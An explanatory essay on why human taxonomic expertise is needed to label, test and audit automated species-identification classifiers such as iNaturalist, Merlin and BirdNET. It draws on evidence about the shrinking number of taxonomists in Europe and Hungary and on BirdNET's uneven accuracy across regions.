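# Keeping enough human expertise to audit automated classifiers: lessons from species identification

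## How automated species identification works and where it needs experts

Automated species identification uses software to identify species from photographs, sound recordings or DNA sequences. Ecologists use it to sort pictures from wildlife cameras and months of sound from unattended recorders. The public mostly uses it through phone apps. *Exploring the landscape of automated species identification apps* (Truong and Van der Wal, 2024) found 250 apps built on the technique, a few of them for dog breeds or rocks, and estimated that the natural-history apps had been downloaded about 125 million times.

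Automated species identification relies on a classifier, a program that assigns an image, sound or DNA sequence to one of a set of categories, usually species. These categories come from taxonomy, the branch of biology that describes and names species and sets the boundaries between them. Taxonomists have described roughly 2 million of an estimated 8.7 million living species (Pollock, Kitzes and colleagues, 2025, *Harnessing artificial intelligence to fill global shortfalls in biodiversity knowledge*), though estimates of the total vary widely. Most species therefore have no name for a classifier to assign.

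### How a specialist names an organism

A specialist identifies species by their characters, the features by which organisms differ. Wäldchen, Rzanny and colleagues (2018), in *Automated plant species identification*, separate quantitative characters, which a botanist counts or measures (plant height, petals per flower), from qualitative ones such as leaf shape or flower colour. The skill lies in knowing which characters reliably separate a species from its relatives. These are called diagnostic characters. A single field scabious, a common grassland plant, has undivided leaves at the base and top but deeply lobed ones on the stem between, while two closely related species may differ only in the number of stamens or the position of the ovary.

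Specialists write these characters into identification keys, which are branching series of choices that narrow the candidates until one name remains. A reader can get a name from a key for almost any specimen, even one from a species the key's author never saw. This is one reason to also write a diagnosis, a minimal statement of what distinguishes the species. Borkent (2021), in *Diagnosing diagnoses*, argues that a good diagnosis lets readers confirm the name they got from the key, and that many published diagnoses fail to distinguish anything.

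*Taxonomic Impediment for Conservation* reports a survey of bees in San Martín, Peru. Evelyn Sánchez sorted the bees into morphospecies, groups of look-alikes that presumably each represent one species. Sánchez and Claus Rasmussen compared bees from each group with reference collections of identified specimens in Lima and in Aarhus, Denmark. They also went through the literature for every genus and asked other experts for help. Some bees still ended up as "sp." because nobody could name them without first revising the whole genus.

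Describing a new species differs from routine identification because the taxonomist has to show that no existing name fits. In *Rhododendron jiucaipingensis (Ericaceae), a new species from Guizhou, China*, botanists measured the plants in the field and under a microscope, compared them with images of herbarium specimens and with all 20 recognised species of the same subgroup, and extended the existing key to include the new one. Guidance for slime moulds, in *Species descriptions in myxomycetes*, calls for two or more differences, preferably qualitative, from the most similar known relative. Pollock and colleagues expect software to flag possible new species and perhaps to help describe them, but so far people have handed over mainly the routine work.

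### From a photograph or a recording to a species name

iNaturalist is a website and app where people post pictures of organisms and other users identify them. Developers trained its identification model on pictures that people had already labeled with names. In training, an algorithm adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's output matches those names. With older systems, researchers had to decide which features to measure, such as the teeth along a leaf's edge, but the neural networks now in use derive their own features from the pictures.

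The software converts a new photograph into an array of numbers, uses the model's weights to calculate a score for each category, and suggests the categories with the highest scores. iNaturalist explains that a second model takes the location and returns the species likely to live there. The site can also suggest a broader group, such as a genus. *Identification Tool Suggestions*, a staff post, describes an early version whose top species suggestion was right 57% of the time. That version offered a broader recommendation in 77% of cases, and those recommendations were right 93% of the time. The species figure is long out of date, but there is still a trade-off between detail and reliability.

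Identifying species by sound works in almost the same way. Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, first converts the audio into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. An image-recognition network then identifies the species from the spectrogram, according to Hoffman and Van Horn in *Behind the Scenes of Sound ID in Merlin*. BirdNET, a similar tool that researchers use heavily, has usually cut recordings into three-second segments and scored each one.

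The software gives each identification a confidence score and reports nothing that scores below a threshold the user sets. In *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance*, Gharibyan and Krishnamachari (2026) ran clean ten-second excerpts of 20 Californian species through a BirdNET demo. The Black Phoebe scored 99.9% and the Northern Mockingbird 23.2%. A threshold of 50% would therefore include the phoebe in a site's species list but omit the mockingbird, although the researchers had picked both recordings for their clear calls.

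The third route is DNA barcoding, in which a laboratory sequences one standard gene and compares it with a library of sequences from identified organisms. Barcoding can distinguish organisms that traditional methods cannot. *From Darwin to the Census of Marine Life* notes that these include the micro-organisms that make up most of the living mass of the oceans. The resulting name is only as reliable as the identification of the organism that the matching sequence came from.

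### Precision and recall

A classifier can report a species that is absent, or miss one that is present. The British Trust for Ornithology (BTO), which runs its own sound classifiers, measures the two errors separately. Precision is the share of the classifier's reports of a species that are correct. Recall is the share of the species' true occurrences that the classifier reports. In the invented example below, 100 out of 1,000 clips contain the call of a Redwing, a small thrush.

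| Threshold | Clips reported as Redwing | Right | Wrong | Redwing clips missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 90/120 = 75% | 90/100 = 90% |
| 0.8 | 75 | 72 | 3 | 28 | 72/75 = 96% | 72/100 = 72% |

Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers recall. Recall also takes more work to measure. A person can find the precision at 0.5 by listening to the 120 reported clips, but to find the recall, they must also check the other 880 for Redwings.

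Precision also depends on how common the bird is, so a figure from one site is a poor guide to precision at another. If the same classifier, with the same threshold of 0.5, is used where only 10 clips in 1,000 contain a Redwing, it still finds nine of them. It raised 30 false alarms on 900 Redwing-free clips before, so it will raise about 33 on 990 now. Precision falls from 75% to 21% as a result.

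### Five points where experts decide

Experts label the training data, set thresholds, build the test set, handle species missing from the training data, and update names after taxonomy changes.

Labelling takes the most hours. Nakano reports in *The Power of Suggestion Part II* that close to 300 birders have annotated more than 225,000 recordings for Merlin, drawing 2.4 million boxes on spectrograms to mark which bird calls when. Timing matters because if a trainer labels a whole 30-second clip "nuthatch" and a wren sings in the background, the model learns the wren's song as a nuthatch's. Experts also check earlier annotations for human mistakes. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Merlin Sound ID* page lists enough expert annotators and enough recordings as the two conditions for covering a region. Only 20% of the world's bird species have the hundred or more recordings that training requires.

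Thresholds need judgement because a confidence score looks like a probability and usually isn't one. *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024) describes the scores as unitless numbers that rise with accuracy in a different way for each species. The remedy is to have people check a sample. One workflow, in *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026), starts from a provisional threshold of 0.50, sends experts a random sample of clips spread across species and score levels, and fits a curve to their verdicts:

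P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · logit(c))))

Here c is the score, logit(c) is ln(c/(1−c)), and a and b are numbers estimated from the checked clips, separately for each species where there are enough. Solving for a 90% chance of being right gives the threshold c*:

logit(c*) = (logit(0.90) − a) / b

In an invented example, a species with a = 1.5 and b = 1 needs a threshold of 0.67, while one with a = −0.5 and the same b needs 0.94. A report of the second species at 0.67 would be right only about 55% of the time. The formula finds the score at which a single report has a 90% chance of being right, so reports above that score are, taken together, right more than 90% of the time. The BirdNET team's threshold calculator lets users set either the chance that a report at the threshold is right or the share of all reports above it that are right.

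This fitting is a form of calibration, which adjusts scores until they match observed accuracy. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) reports significant improvement from just ten minutes of labelled recordings, though someone who knows the local birds still has to label them. *Beyond Discrimination* (2026) treats the need for this extra data as a severe bottleneck and describes the thresholds practitioners use as often arbitrary.

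Whether false identifications or missed ones matter more depends on how the classifier is used, which a precision-recall curve doesn't show. Merlin's developers aim for 90% precision and 70% recall before they release a species, a setting meant for beginners, who lose trust in a tool that keeps making false identifications. Grant Van Horn, its lead developer, told Nakano that a version for eBird, Cornell's database of sightings, might accept lower recall for higher precision. In tests on 4,225 one-minute recordings from around the world, *Optimisation of passive acoustic bird surveys* (2025) found that BirdNET thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3 were best for detecting individual calls, while about 0.5 was better for identifying which species are in a community.

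Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples that they must keep out of training. Someone has to decide what goes into it and which names count as correct. *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (loarie, 2026), a post on iNaturalist's blog, presented a model covering 112,613 taxa (species and some broader groups), with accuracy estimates from 1,000 random "Research Grade" observations in each group of organisms. An observation generally earns Research Grade status when users agree on its species. Newer versions have since replaced that model. The choice of test photographs can by itself change the measured accuracy. In *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, iNaturalist staff describe accuracy figures that drifted from month to month and name differences in test sampling as one possible cause.

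Classifiers can fail less noticeably on species outside their training data. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, warns that a specialist classifier may give such an animal the most similar label it has, unless the workflow allows "unknown" as an answer. Developers can't simply make the model stricter, because a classifier has to tolerate large variation within a species, and Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this conflicts with rejecting unfamiliar species. In 2019 a Colombian student, David Alejandro Sánchez Gómez, uploaded a photograph of an orchid from a mountain near Sonsón that no model could have identified by name, because the species had not yet been named. At least seven other users had photographed the same plant. According to iNaturalist's blog, another user, Mark Wilson, contacted him and suggested describing it as a new species. Sánchez Gómez brought in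 an orchid specialist, Yudy Gallego, and after repeated field visits and the dissection of tiny flowers, the plant was named *Pleurothallis maitamae*.

Finally, species names go out of date as evidence accumulates and taxonomists split one species into several or merge several into one. Paez Salamanca describes a Colombian conservation project that used ChatGPT for first identifications. ChatGPT gave a superseded name for a porcupine that taxonomists described in 2025 as *Coendou vossi*. New training data will not fix this automatically, because old photographs keep their old labels and some don't show the feature that separates the new species from its relatives. Ferreira de Lima, Grittz and colleagues (2026), in *Ten rules for robust taxonomy in ecological datasets*, advise researchers to store the original identification along with every later change, who made it and when.

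### Checking one answer and checking the classifier

Verification means checking one identification. An audit estimates how often a classifier is right across a set of identifications, usually by verifying a sample of them. For example, a birder who confirms one reported rare warbler has verified that record but learned almost nothing about the accuracy of the classifier's other ten thousand reports.

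Both need a reference standard to take as the right answer, such as an expert's judgement, a specimen or a DNA sequence. The standard has to come from somewhere other than the classifier. If a classifier names 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, specialists who label the photographs independently will measure its accuracy as 90%. If they see the classifier's suggestions first and adopt half of the wrong ones, 50 errors will be counted as correct and measured accuracy will rise to 95%. If they always adopt the suggestion, measured accuracy will reach 100%, even though the classifier still gets the same 100 photographs wrong.

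Real systems sit somewhere along that line. According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, test photographs must have a Community ID, the name that users' identifications jointly support. The site offers these users machine suggestions, so the fewer of them who examine the organism independently, the more the test overstates the model's accuracy. In *Auditing recordings*, BTO tells users of its sound classifiers to accept an identification only if they could look at the recording and assign it to that species themselves.

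That rule depends on people who can identify specimens without the classifier. Training them takes years, often within a single group of organisms, according to *Speeding up taxonomy in the digital age*, a paper on a classifier for freshwater snails. Much of that training has been routine identification: sorting the catch, running specimens through keys, and comparing them with named specimens. A monitoring programme can hand this work to a classifier and free its specialists for harder cases, but it still needs people who can tell when the classifier is wrong. Its current specialists learned to do that largely through the routine work it is handing over. For many groups of organisms, the number of specialists was falling before the software was good enough to do any of this work.

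## How far taxonomic expertise has shrunk

Taxonomic expertise is the ability to describe, delimit and reliably identify the species of a group of organisms. Researchers measure it by counting the people who publish taxonomic papers, surveying specialists, or checking who can still identify each group of animals in a country. Some results suggest that taxonomists are disappearing and others that there are more of them than ever, mostly because the researchers counted different people.

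### The European Red List of Insect Taxonomists

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) ranks species by extinction risk in its Red List. In 2022, IUCN, the publisher Pensoft and CETAF (a consortium of European natural history institutions) applied the same idea to the people who study insects. The European Union had commissioned the work.

*European Red List of Insect Taxonomists* (Stoyanova, 2023) reports 1,527 self-declared taxonomists from 44 countries, 1,196 of them from the EU. These taxonomists responded to a survey about their qualifications and work. The team also searched thousands of papers from the previous decade for the number, location and productivity of insect taxonomists.

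The team then rated the expertise available for 29 insect orders against numerical criteria. An order is a large unit of classification, such as all beetles or all flies. The ratings range from Eroded Capacity, equivalent to Extinct, to Adequate Capacity, equivalent to Least Concern. According to CETAF's *Who will save us?*, 41.4% of the orders (12 of 29) don't have enough taxonomists. Within the EU, the figure is 34.5% (10 of 29).

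These percentages weight every order equally, although beetles have about 400,000 described species worldwide and some orders have very few. They also hide differences between countries. The four largest orders are the beetles, the flies, the butterflies and moths, and the group that contains wasps, bees and ants. Stoyanova reports that more than 80% of countries have some coverage of these, but only a few have adequate capacity. The European Commission's flyer *European Red List of Insect Taxonomists* adds that no country has full capacity across all insect groups.

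Czechia, Germany and Russia ranked highest for taxonomic expertise. Albania, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta had too few taxonomists. Richer countries generally have more experts, and the shortage is more evident in the countries with the most species. CETAF cites Romania as a country with many insects and little expertise. A classifier used in such a country can make more kinds of mistakes, and fewer people there would notice them.

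CETAF also says that Europe is losing its insect taxonomists and that those who remain are ageing. The 41.4% figure describes capacity at only one time, though, and showing a decline requires counts from different years.

### Hungary, species by species

The zoologist László Papp discovered 747 species new to science and added more than 2,000 to the list of Hungary's fauna. When he died in 2021, fly identification in Hungary practically ended, according to *Határozási krízis* ("identification crisis"; Páll-Gergely and Csabai, 2025). Páll-Gergely and Csabai admit to a slight exaggeration, but for most of the country's nearly 6,000 species of flies and mosquitoes, they know of nobody who could identify them.

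Papp's death prompted the two zoologists and many colleagues to find out how many other groups were in the same position. They listed all 35,912 animal species reported from Hungary in print and worked out how many Hungarian experts could identify each.

| Hungarian experts able to identify the species | Species | Share of the fauna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,274 | 42.5% |
| One or two | 12,040 | 33.5% |
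| Three or more | 8,595 | 23.9% |

The species without an expert include flies, various wasps, some mites and several groups of worms. Groups with only one expert are vulnerable too, because that expert has often retired or even left the field. Hungary has more than 700 species of wild bees and only one specialist who knows them, who is elderly. By contrast, several hundred amateur and professional birdwatchers can identify all or nearly all of the roughly 420 bird species.

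*The Silent Extinction of Species and Taxonomists* (Löbl, Klausnitzer and colleagues, 2023), an opinion article by four taxonomists, has a slightly different figure of 42.7% without a national expert. Páll-Gergely gave them the number in a personal communication before the full study came out. They conclude that Hungarian taxonomists can reliably identify only 23.6% of the country's animals. That seems too pessimistic, because 23.6% is about the share with three or more experts, and a species with one expert can still be identified while that person is willing and able to work. But a single expert can't provide an independent second opinion, so if a classifier and the only Hungarian bee specialist disagree, nobody else in the country can settle the matter.

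When a species has no expert in Hungary, Hungarian researchers may still be able to send specimens to one abroad. But Páll-Gergely, Kontschán and colleagues warn in *Identification crisis* (2024), the journal article that is the source of these figures, that foreign expertise is declining just as fast.

The evidence for a trend comes from 4,343 publications between 1970 and 2020 that recorded where animals occur in Hungary. The number of such papers on invertebrates rose until about 2010 and then fell almost to its 1970 level. The number of people actively publishing them also peaked and then collapsed. The timing surprised even specialists. A 2007 special issue of a Hungarian science journal on the state of animal taxonomy in the country contained no hint of a decline, which had not yet begun according to the later data.

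Publications are an imperfect measure of skill. Páll-Gergely and Csabai say that some experts still collect records but don't publish them, because such papers hardly help a career. They also couldn't reconstruct what share of the fauna Hungarians could identify in earlier decades, though they guess that the 2000s were the best time. One clue to the earlier share is that about 62% of the fauna has had an identification book written for it at some point, while only 57% now has any expert. Many of those books are out of date.

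In Britain the fall seems to have started half a century earlier, but the evidence is thinner. Löbl and colleagues state that the numbers of taxonomic publications and authors there have declined steadily since the middle of the 20th century. Their source is a 2002 paper, so the claim is second-hand and doesn't cover the last two decades. Entomologists who spoke to Times Higher Education remember a similar decline. One said Britain's community of insect specialists was among the largest in the world until about the 1930s, and dated its decline to the late 1950s and 1960s, when a generation of experts apparently left no successors.

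### More authors than ever

In contrast, *The population ecology and social behaviour of taxonomists* (Joppa, Roberts and Pimm, 2011) found more taxonomists than ever before, defining them as people who describe new species. Newer data show a similar trend for some groups. *Croaking for haste*, a 2026 paper on how long it takes to describe a frog, found a steady increase in the number of authors involved in frog descriptions.

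Specialists on Brazilian plants also report growth. In a survey for *Protecting hidden treasures* (2025), 83% of experts on eudicots, the largest group of flowering plants, said that taxonomic work on their group had increased between 1980 and 2020, as did 88% of experts on monocots, the group that includes grasses and orchids. The shares were lower for the last decade alone, at 66% and 69%. These figures reflect the impressions of current experts, so they leave out any plant family that no longer has one.

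The usual reply to the rising counts is that not everyone credited on a species description is a taxonomist. Papers in most sciences have more authors than they used to, and counts of authors now often include the person who sequenced the DNA or organised the expedition as well as the person who recognised the species as new.

For *Balancing the supply and demand for taxonomy*, Groom, De Nolf and colleagues (2026) searched 474 journals for taxonomic papers published between 2014 and 2023, using words such as "new species" and "checklist", and extracted every author with a European affiliation. After merging duplicate names, they had 31,521 people. The survey for the Red List had found 1,527 Europeans who called themselves insect taxonomists. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since the first covers all organisms and the second only the insect specialists who answered. Even so, a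 twentyfold difference suggests that many of the 31,521 would not describe themselves as taxonomists. The search was designed to include anyone who had published taxonomic work, whether or not taxonomy was their main job.

Counting authors also misses some experts. Groom and colleagues point out that experienced specialists may publish little and spend their time identifying specimens for monitoring schemes, writing identification keys and looking after collections. Much of Europe's insect expertise belongs to amateurs and independent specialists, some of them recognised authorities.

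Between 2000 and 2014, European taxonomists described 3,968 new species of rove beetles, a huge family of mostly small, short-winged beetles. According to Löbl and colleagues, 24 paid professionals described 519 of these, while 44 amateurs and retired people described almost all the rest. That is about 22 species for each professional and 78 for each unpaid taxonomist. The field looks as if it is thriving when measured by new species or the number of people describing them, but 87% of the output depends on people whom no institution pays or is obliged to replace.

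The number of authors can therefore rise while expertise falls. Suppose a museum employs six taxonomists in 1980, who together can identify 9,000 of their country's 10,000 insect species. By 2020 it employs two, who can identify 3,000. Meanwhile, universities have begun to describe new species from DNA, and 40 people are authors on the resulting papers, most of them sequencers, field workers or statisticians. The number of people describing species has risen from six to 42, but the number of species that anyone in the country can identify has fallen by two thirds.

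The numbers are invented, but *New Species in the Old World* described much the same combination in Europe in 2012. It found a growing number of active taxonomists, many of them outside the profession, while universities were turning taxonomy posts into ecology and conservation posts.

Geography explains another part of the disagreement. Institutions that used to lead the field have lost taxonomists while other regions have gained them, so the worldwide total can rise even as some countries lose their experts. The number of fungal species described each year has grown, for example, but *The Rise of China in Fungal Taxonomic Studies and Biodiversity Cataloging* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth to China. Without the Chinese data, the annual number has stayed roughly level over the past decade and has fallen slightly since a peak in 2020. The gains have not reached every region, and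 *Trends in botanical exploration in Nigeria* (2024) describes a shortage of taxonomists across tropical Africa.

That paper also cites a worldwide survey as a sign of an ageing profession, because more than half of the taxonomists who answered were established or late in their careers. This is weak evidence on its own. People spend more years as established researchers than as students and beginners, so we would expect most to be established even in a profession that replaces everyone who leaves.

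Checking a classifier requires people who can identify the species found where it will be used, so the Hungarian count is the useful one. The number of people who describe new species is a poor substitute. A Belgian botanist who describes orchids from New Guinea adds to Europe's total of taxonomists but may be no help with Belgian mosses. Groom and colleagues could not separate experts on European species from experts on tropical ones, because few papers record the study area in machine-readable form.

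Their data show that few specialists of any kind publish on segmented worms, corals and jellyfish, sponges, microscopic algae and many fungi. Among the large insect orders, there are about 59 authors for every 1,000 described species of wasps, bees and ants, compared with 38 for flies and 35 for true bugs. Those figures cover ten years of publications, and many of the authors may know only a few of the species in their order.

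### Why so few experts have successors

Retirement is the immediate cause of most losses of taxonomic expertise. Since every profession has retirements, the harder question is why nobody replaces the taxonomists who retire.

One reason is that specialists in obscure groups often do not choose them. Páll-Gergely and Csabai interviewed 42 Hungarians who work on unpopular animals such as springtails, worms and small beetles that are hard to identify. Twenty-six (62%) said that somebody else, usually a respected professor or museum curator, had given them their group. From the 1960s to the 1990s at least, many Hungarian zoologists believed that every group of animals should have a specialist, and they steered students towards the groups that had none. (They also believed that one specialist per group was enough, which helps to explain the middle row of the table.) Universities now have hardly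 any teachers who do this, and very few students take up mites, though students still take up butterflies without encouragement.

Teaching has also shrunk in other countries. Löbl and colleagues describe a long decline in taxonomic training at universities in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, and write that biology departments rarely accept taxonomy as the subject of a doctorate. In England and the United States, funding for taxonomic projects has been falling since at least the 1990s. The US National Science Foundation paid for a programme to train young taxonomists, but the programme didn't create the permanent posts they would have needed afterwards.

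Short contracts are a particular problem for revisions, which taxonomists regard as their best work. In a revision, a taxonomist re-examines every known species in a group, reading descriptions from two centuries in several languages and borrowing specimens from museums around the world. This can take many years, too long for a three-year contract, and an unfinished revision may do more harm than good.

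A revision also yields a single publication, and this matters because of the way universities judge researchers. Many have relied on the Impact Factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal. For 2025 it would be:

Impact Factor = (citations in 2025 to items the journal published in 2023 and 2024) / (citable items it published in 2023 and 2024)

Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the journal impact factor in the 1960s to help select journals for a citation index. Institutions in many countries later used it to evaluate scientists, against Garfield's advice. Taxonomists do badly by this measure because it ignores citations to papers more than two years old, and taxonomic work stays useful for much longer. When Frank-Thorsten Krell, who co-wrote *The Silent Extinction*, checked a few large monographs, the works they cited were on average 61 years old.

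The same system rewards people for choosing popular groups. A butterfly specialist has many colleagues who may cite a new paper, while a soil mite specialist has very few. Löbl and colleagues also point out that dozens of short papers, each describing one species, look better on a CV than one revision covering them all. Splitting the work this way would raise the number of publications without adding much to anyone's ability to identify members of the group.

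Páll-Gergely and Csabai found contact details for 123 Hungarian experts whose output had fallen and asked them why. The 61 who replied mainly blamed more administrative work, pressure to publish in prestigious journals and employers who didn't value such research. Some added that they had lost customers, because national parks that used to order surveys of all kinds of animals now mostly want to monitor the species listed in EU conservation law. People may not be the best judges of why they publish less, and half of those asked didn't answer. Still, their explanations fit what Löbl and colleagues describe elsewhere.

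Groom and colleagues found a related pattern across Europe, where orders with more species on the lists of the EU's Birds and Habitats Directives have more authors than their number of species alone would predict. Policy may attract taxonomists, or taxonomists may get their favourite species onto the lists, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations. Either way, groups without specialists tend to stay without them, because nobody can assess whether their species are threatened, and without an assessment there is no legal reason to pay for a specialist.

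These declines began before AI classifiers could have caused them. Neural networks began to outperform older methods of image recognition in 2012, and species apps built on them reached the public some years later. By then British entomology had been declining for about half a century, and funding in England and the United States for two decades or more. Only the decline in Hungary overlaps with the spread of modern classifiers, but it began slightly earlier, around 2010, and none of the reasons Páll-Gergely and Csabai list involves software. Classifiers may still be making the shortage worse now by taking routine work away from beginners.

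### Could AI make naturalists more valuable?

Mammola (2026) argues in *Will AI inadvertently push a natural history renaissance?* that AI could help by putting naturalists and field ecologists back in demand, provided that institutions act. AI is automating programming and statistical modelling, the skills on which quantitative ecologists have built their careers, but an automated analysis is still only as good as its data. As analysis gets easier, expert observation becomes the scarce part of the work.

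Sun (2026) is more worried about the expertise that has already been lost. Thirty years after the conservation biologist Reed Noss warned that naturalists were dying off, researchers have global databases, satellite data and AI, but field study and taxonomy have lost support. Sun argues that this reduces the supply of observations and also makes identifications less reliable, because there are fewer experts. Researchers who spend little time in nature may also miss the unusual sightings that lead to new hypotheses, and may be worse at judging a model's predictions. This matters most where climate change or invasive species have altered the relationships that held when a model's training data was collected, because the model may then make errors that only someone who knows the place would notice.

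Sun and Mammola argue about what should or could happen, and neither shows that employers have started to hire more naturalists. Sun's point about judging models is a reason to want more experts, but Mammola's hope depends on someone paying them. In taxonomy, agreement that experts are needed has failed for decades to bring enough funding. Löbl and colleagues quote an entomologist, Michael Claridge, who observed some thirty years earlier that almost everybody agreed on the need for more taxonomy while funding for research and training remained completely inadequate. Groom and colleagues' explanation is that public money pays for most taxonomy, so a shortage doesn't push up wages and draw people in as it might in a commercial trade. The supply of experts therefore depends on funders and institutions deciding to pay for them.

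Mosses and their relatives are small, hard to identify and not very popular, yet they feature prominently among the European species that assessors have marked as needing taxonomic research. Groom and colleagues attribute this to a large group of dedicated specialists who assessed them in a project partly funded by LIFE, the EU's environmental funding programme.

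## What missing expertise does to training labels and test data

Where experts are scarce, a classifier may learn wrong labels, its test data may leave out whole regions or groups of organisms, and people may miss its mistakes in everyday use. These effects are plausible, but it is much harder to show that the shortage of experts causes them, because regions with few experts often also have few recordings, little research money and many species.

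### Wrong labels in the training data

In *If AI writes the paper, who validates the plankton?*, Calbet (2026) argues that expert validation is becoming the bottleneck in plankton research. Imaging instruments photograph plankton far faster than people can sort the pictures, and classifiers now do much of the sorting. Like Mammola, Calbet expects expert judgement to become scarce as AI makes the rest of the work easier. In plankton research, this judgement means telling whether an organism has the right name, whether a laboratory culture is healthy, or whether a tidy result is a biological artefact. Calbet thinks AI makes the consequences of losing these skills visible but did not cause the loss.

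Biologists recorded *Acartia margalefi*, a copepod (a tiny crustacean), as the similar *Acartia clausi* until Alcaraz described it as a separate species in 1976. Telling the two apart requires examining fine details closely, including the fifth swimming leg. A classifier trained on the older names would have had one category for both species.

An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images labelled *A. clausi*, of which 200 actually show *A. margalefi*. A classifier that calls all of them *A. clausi* scores 100%. A specialist who examined the legs of the original specimens would put its accuracy at 80%. Adding more images labelled the same way would not change the score.

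Random labelling mistakes are easier to detect than consistent ones. If tired labellers mix up names at random, the classifier can't reproduce their mistakes in the test set, so its measured accuracy falls and the developers have a reason to check the labels. When the same mistake runs through both the training and the test data, the classifier learns it and its wrong answers match the test labels, so measured accuracy doesn't fall.

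A shortage of experts could lead to wrong labels, because a group without a specialist has nobody to discover that one name covers two species. The copepod is an awkward example, though, because before 1976 even a laboratory full of plankton experts would have used the same wrong name. Nobody had yet done the research, and hiring more people to label images doesn't fix a gap in taxonomy.

Calbet's article reports no new data, so it can't say how often plankton classifiers learn wrong names. It does predict that datasets with better expert checking will give more stable ecological results. It also predicts that the harm from errors will depend heavily on the question: a modest error rate might barely affect an estimate of total plankton mass but badly distort a study of which species eat which. Calbet proposes several ways to find out:

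- Experts re-identify the contents of automated datasets blind, without seeing the classifier's answers.
- Researchers run controlled exercises in which people reclassify the same material.
- Modellers add realistic rates of error to community data, food-web analyses and models of carbon flow, and measure how far the results move.
- Geneticists compare DNA records that have a voucher specimen (a preserved organism others can re-examine) with records that have none.
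- Computational and organismal specialists design experiments together.

### Test data from too few places

The classifier for Balkan freshwater snails mentioned in the first section shows how much a test can miss. *Speeding up taxonomy in the digital age* used 697 snails of 20 species, collected from 31 sites over 18 years. Each site had only one of the species, so a simple program could name every snail correctly from the site's coordinates, climate and elevation, without any information about the shell.

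The team removed these clues before training the real system. On snails from sites that were also in the training data, it reached an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On snails from new sites, the classifier's F1 score fell as low as 0.14, but retraining with two or three newly labelled specimens quickly restored performance. Labelling so few specimens takes very little expert work, though for these snails it can require dissection or DNA sequencing. A team with no one able to do this would not get the labels and might never learn that the score had fallen.

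BirdNET, the bird-sound classifier, has had a much larger test. *A global assessment of BirdNET performance*, by Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues, used 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 sites in 28 countries or regions. For each site, an ornithologist who knew the local birds marked when each vocalisation began and ended, replaying the recording as often as necessary. The researchers then ran BirdNET version 2.4 at its default threshold of 0.1 and compared its detections with the ornithologists' annotations. They counted a species as missed even if BirdNET had no category for it, because they wanted to know what a user in that region would get.

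| Region | Species the experts identified | Share BirdNET has a category for | Precision | Recall | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 84% | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Asia | 106 | 95% | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Central and South America | 482 | 99% | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Europe | 182 | 99% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| North America (with Mexico) | 164 | 99% | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
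| Oceania | 54 | 72% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

BirdNET's precision is fairly similar everywhere, but its recall varies by region. It found about half of the vocalisations in Europe and North America, but only a quarter in Africa and Asia. The 95% confidence intervals for recall in Africa and Asia lie entirely below those for Europe and the Americas, while the intervals for precision overlap.

The last column summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, with higher values better, but the published values can't have come from the printed formula. That formula divides the area under the precision-recall curve by the range of recall, which should give the average precision over that range. The average can't be lower than the lowest precision, yet for lists of species in Oceania, Funosas and colleagues report an area of 0.35 and a precision that never fell below 0.62. The published areas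 look more like the result of multiplying by the range, which would penalise low recall twice. The ranking of continents may well stay the same after a correction, but the twofold gap in recall is a safer measure of the difference than a six- or eightfold gap in area.

Many users only want to know which species live at a site, so the researchers counted a species as correct if BirdNET identified it correctly at least once. Precision was then 0.62 in Oceania and between 0.27 and 0.37 everywhere else. Even in Europe, about seven out of ten species on an unchecked list were wrong. A higher threshold removes many of these errors, but the researchers still conclude that expert validation is indispensable.

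The test recordings were unevenly spread across regions. Europe and Central and South America each had at least 20 sites and more than 1,100 recordings, while the other regions each had three to nine sites and fewer than 500 recordings. All the recordings from Oceania came from Hawaii and New Caledonia, and many of the European ones came from Spain. No test recordings came from farmland or cities. The figures for Africa and Asia therefore come from a handful of places, and a user elsewhere on those continents can't assume they apply. BirdNET's precision varied between earlier studies even for one widespread species, the common raven, with values of 0.29, 0.66 and 0.94.

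### Why BirdNET misses more birds in Africa and Asia

One possible reason BirdNET misses more species in some regions than in others is that it has no category for some of the birds. In published counts, BirdNET correctly detected 49% of the species that experts found in Africa and 82% of those in Europe, a gap of 33 percentage points. Excluding species without a category changes the figures to 58% and 83%, which leaves a gap of 25 points. By this rough check, missing categories explain only about a quarter of the gap between Africa and Europe. They explain nearly all of the gap between Oceania and Europe, because the same exclusion raises Oceania's detection rate from 59% to 82%.

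BirdNET also uses a list of species likely to occur at each place and time of year, based on eBird sightings. In Asia, 10% of the species experts identified were in BirdNET's vocabulary but missing from the lists. The rufous-faced warbler was one of the species experts annotated most often, but it was missing from most lists and BirdNET never reported it. More local observers could fix this without changing the sound model.

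Funosas and colleagues suspect that the main cause is a lack of training recordings, since public sound libraries hold far more from Europe and North America than from Africa and Asia. Evidence from Hawaii, the source of half the Oceanian test data, offers some support. A Hawaiian research group gave BirdNET's developers a large set of annotated recordings, which may have helped BirdNET there. However, Hawaiian bird communities also have few species, which makes the birds easier to tell apart.

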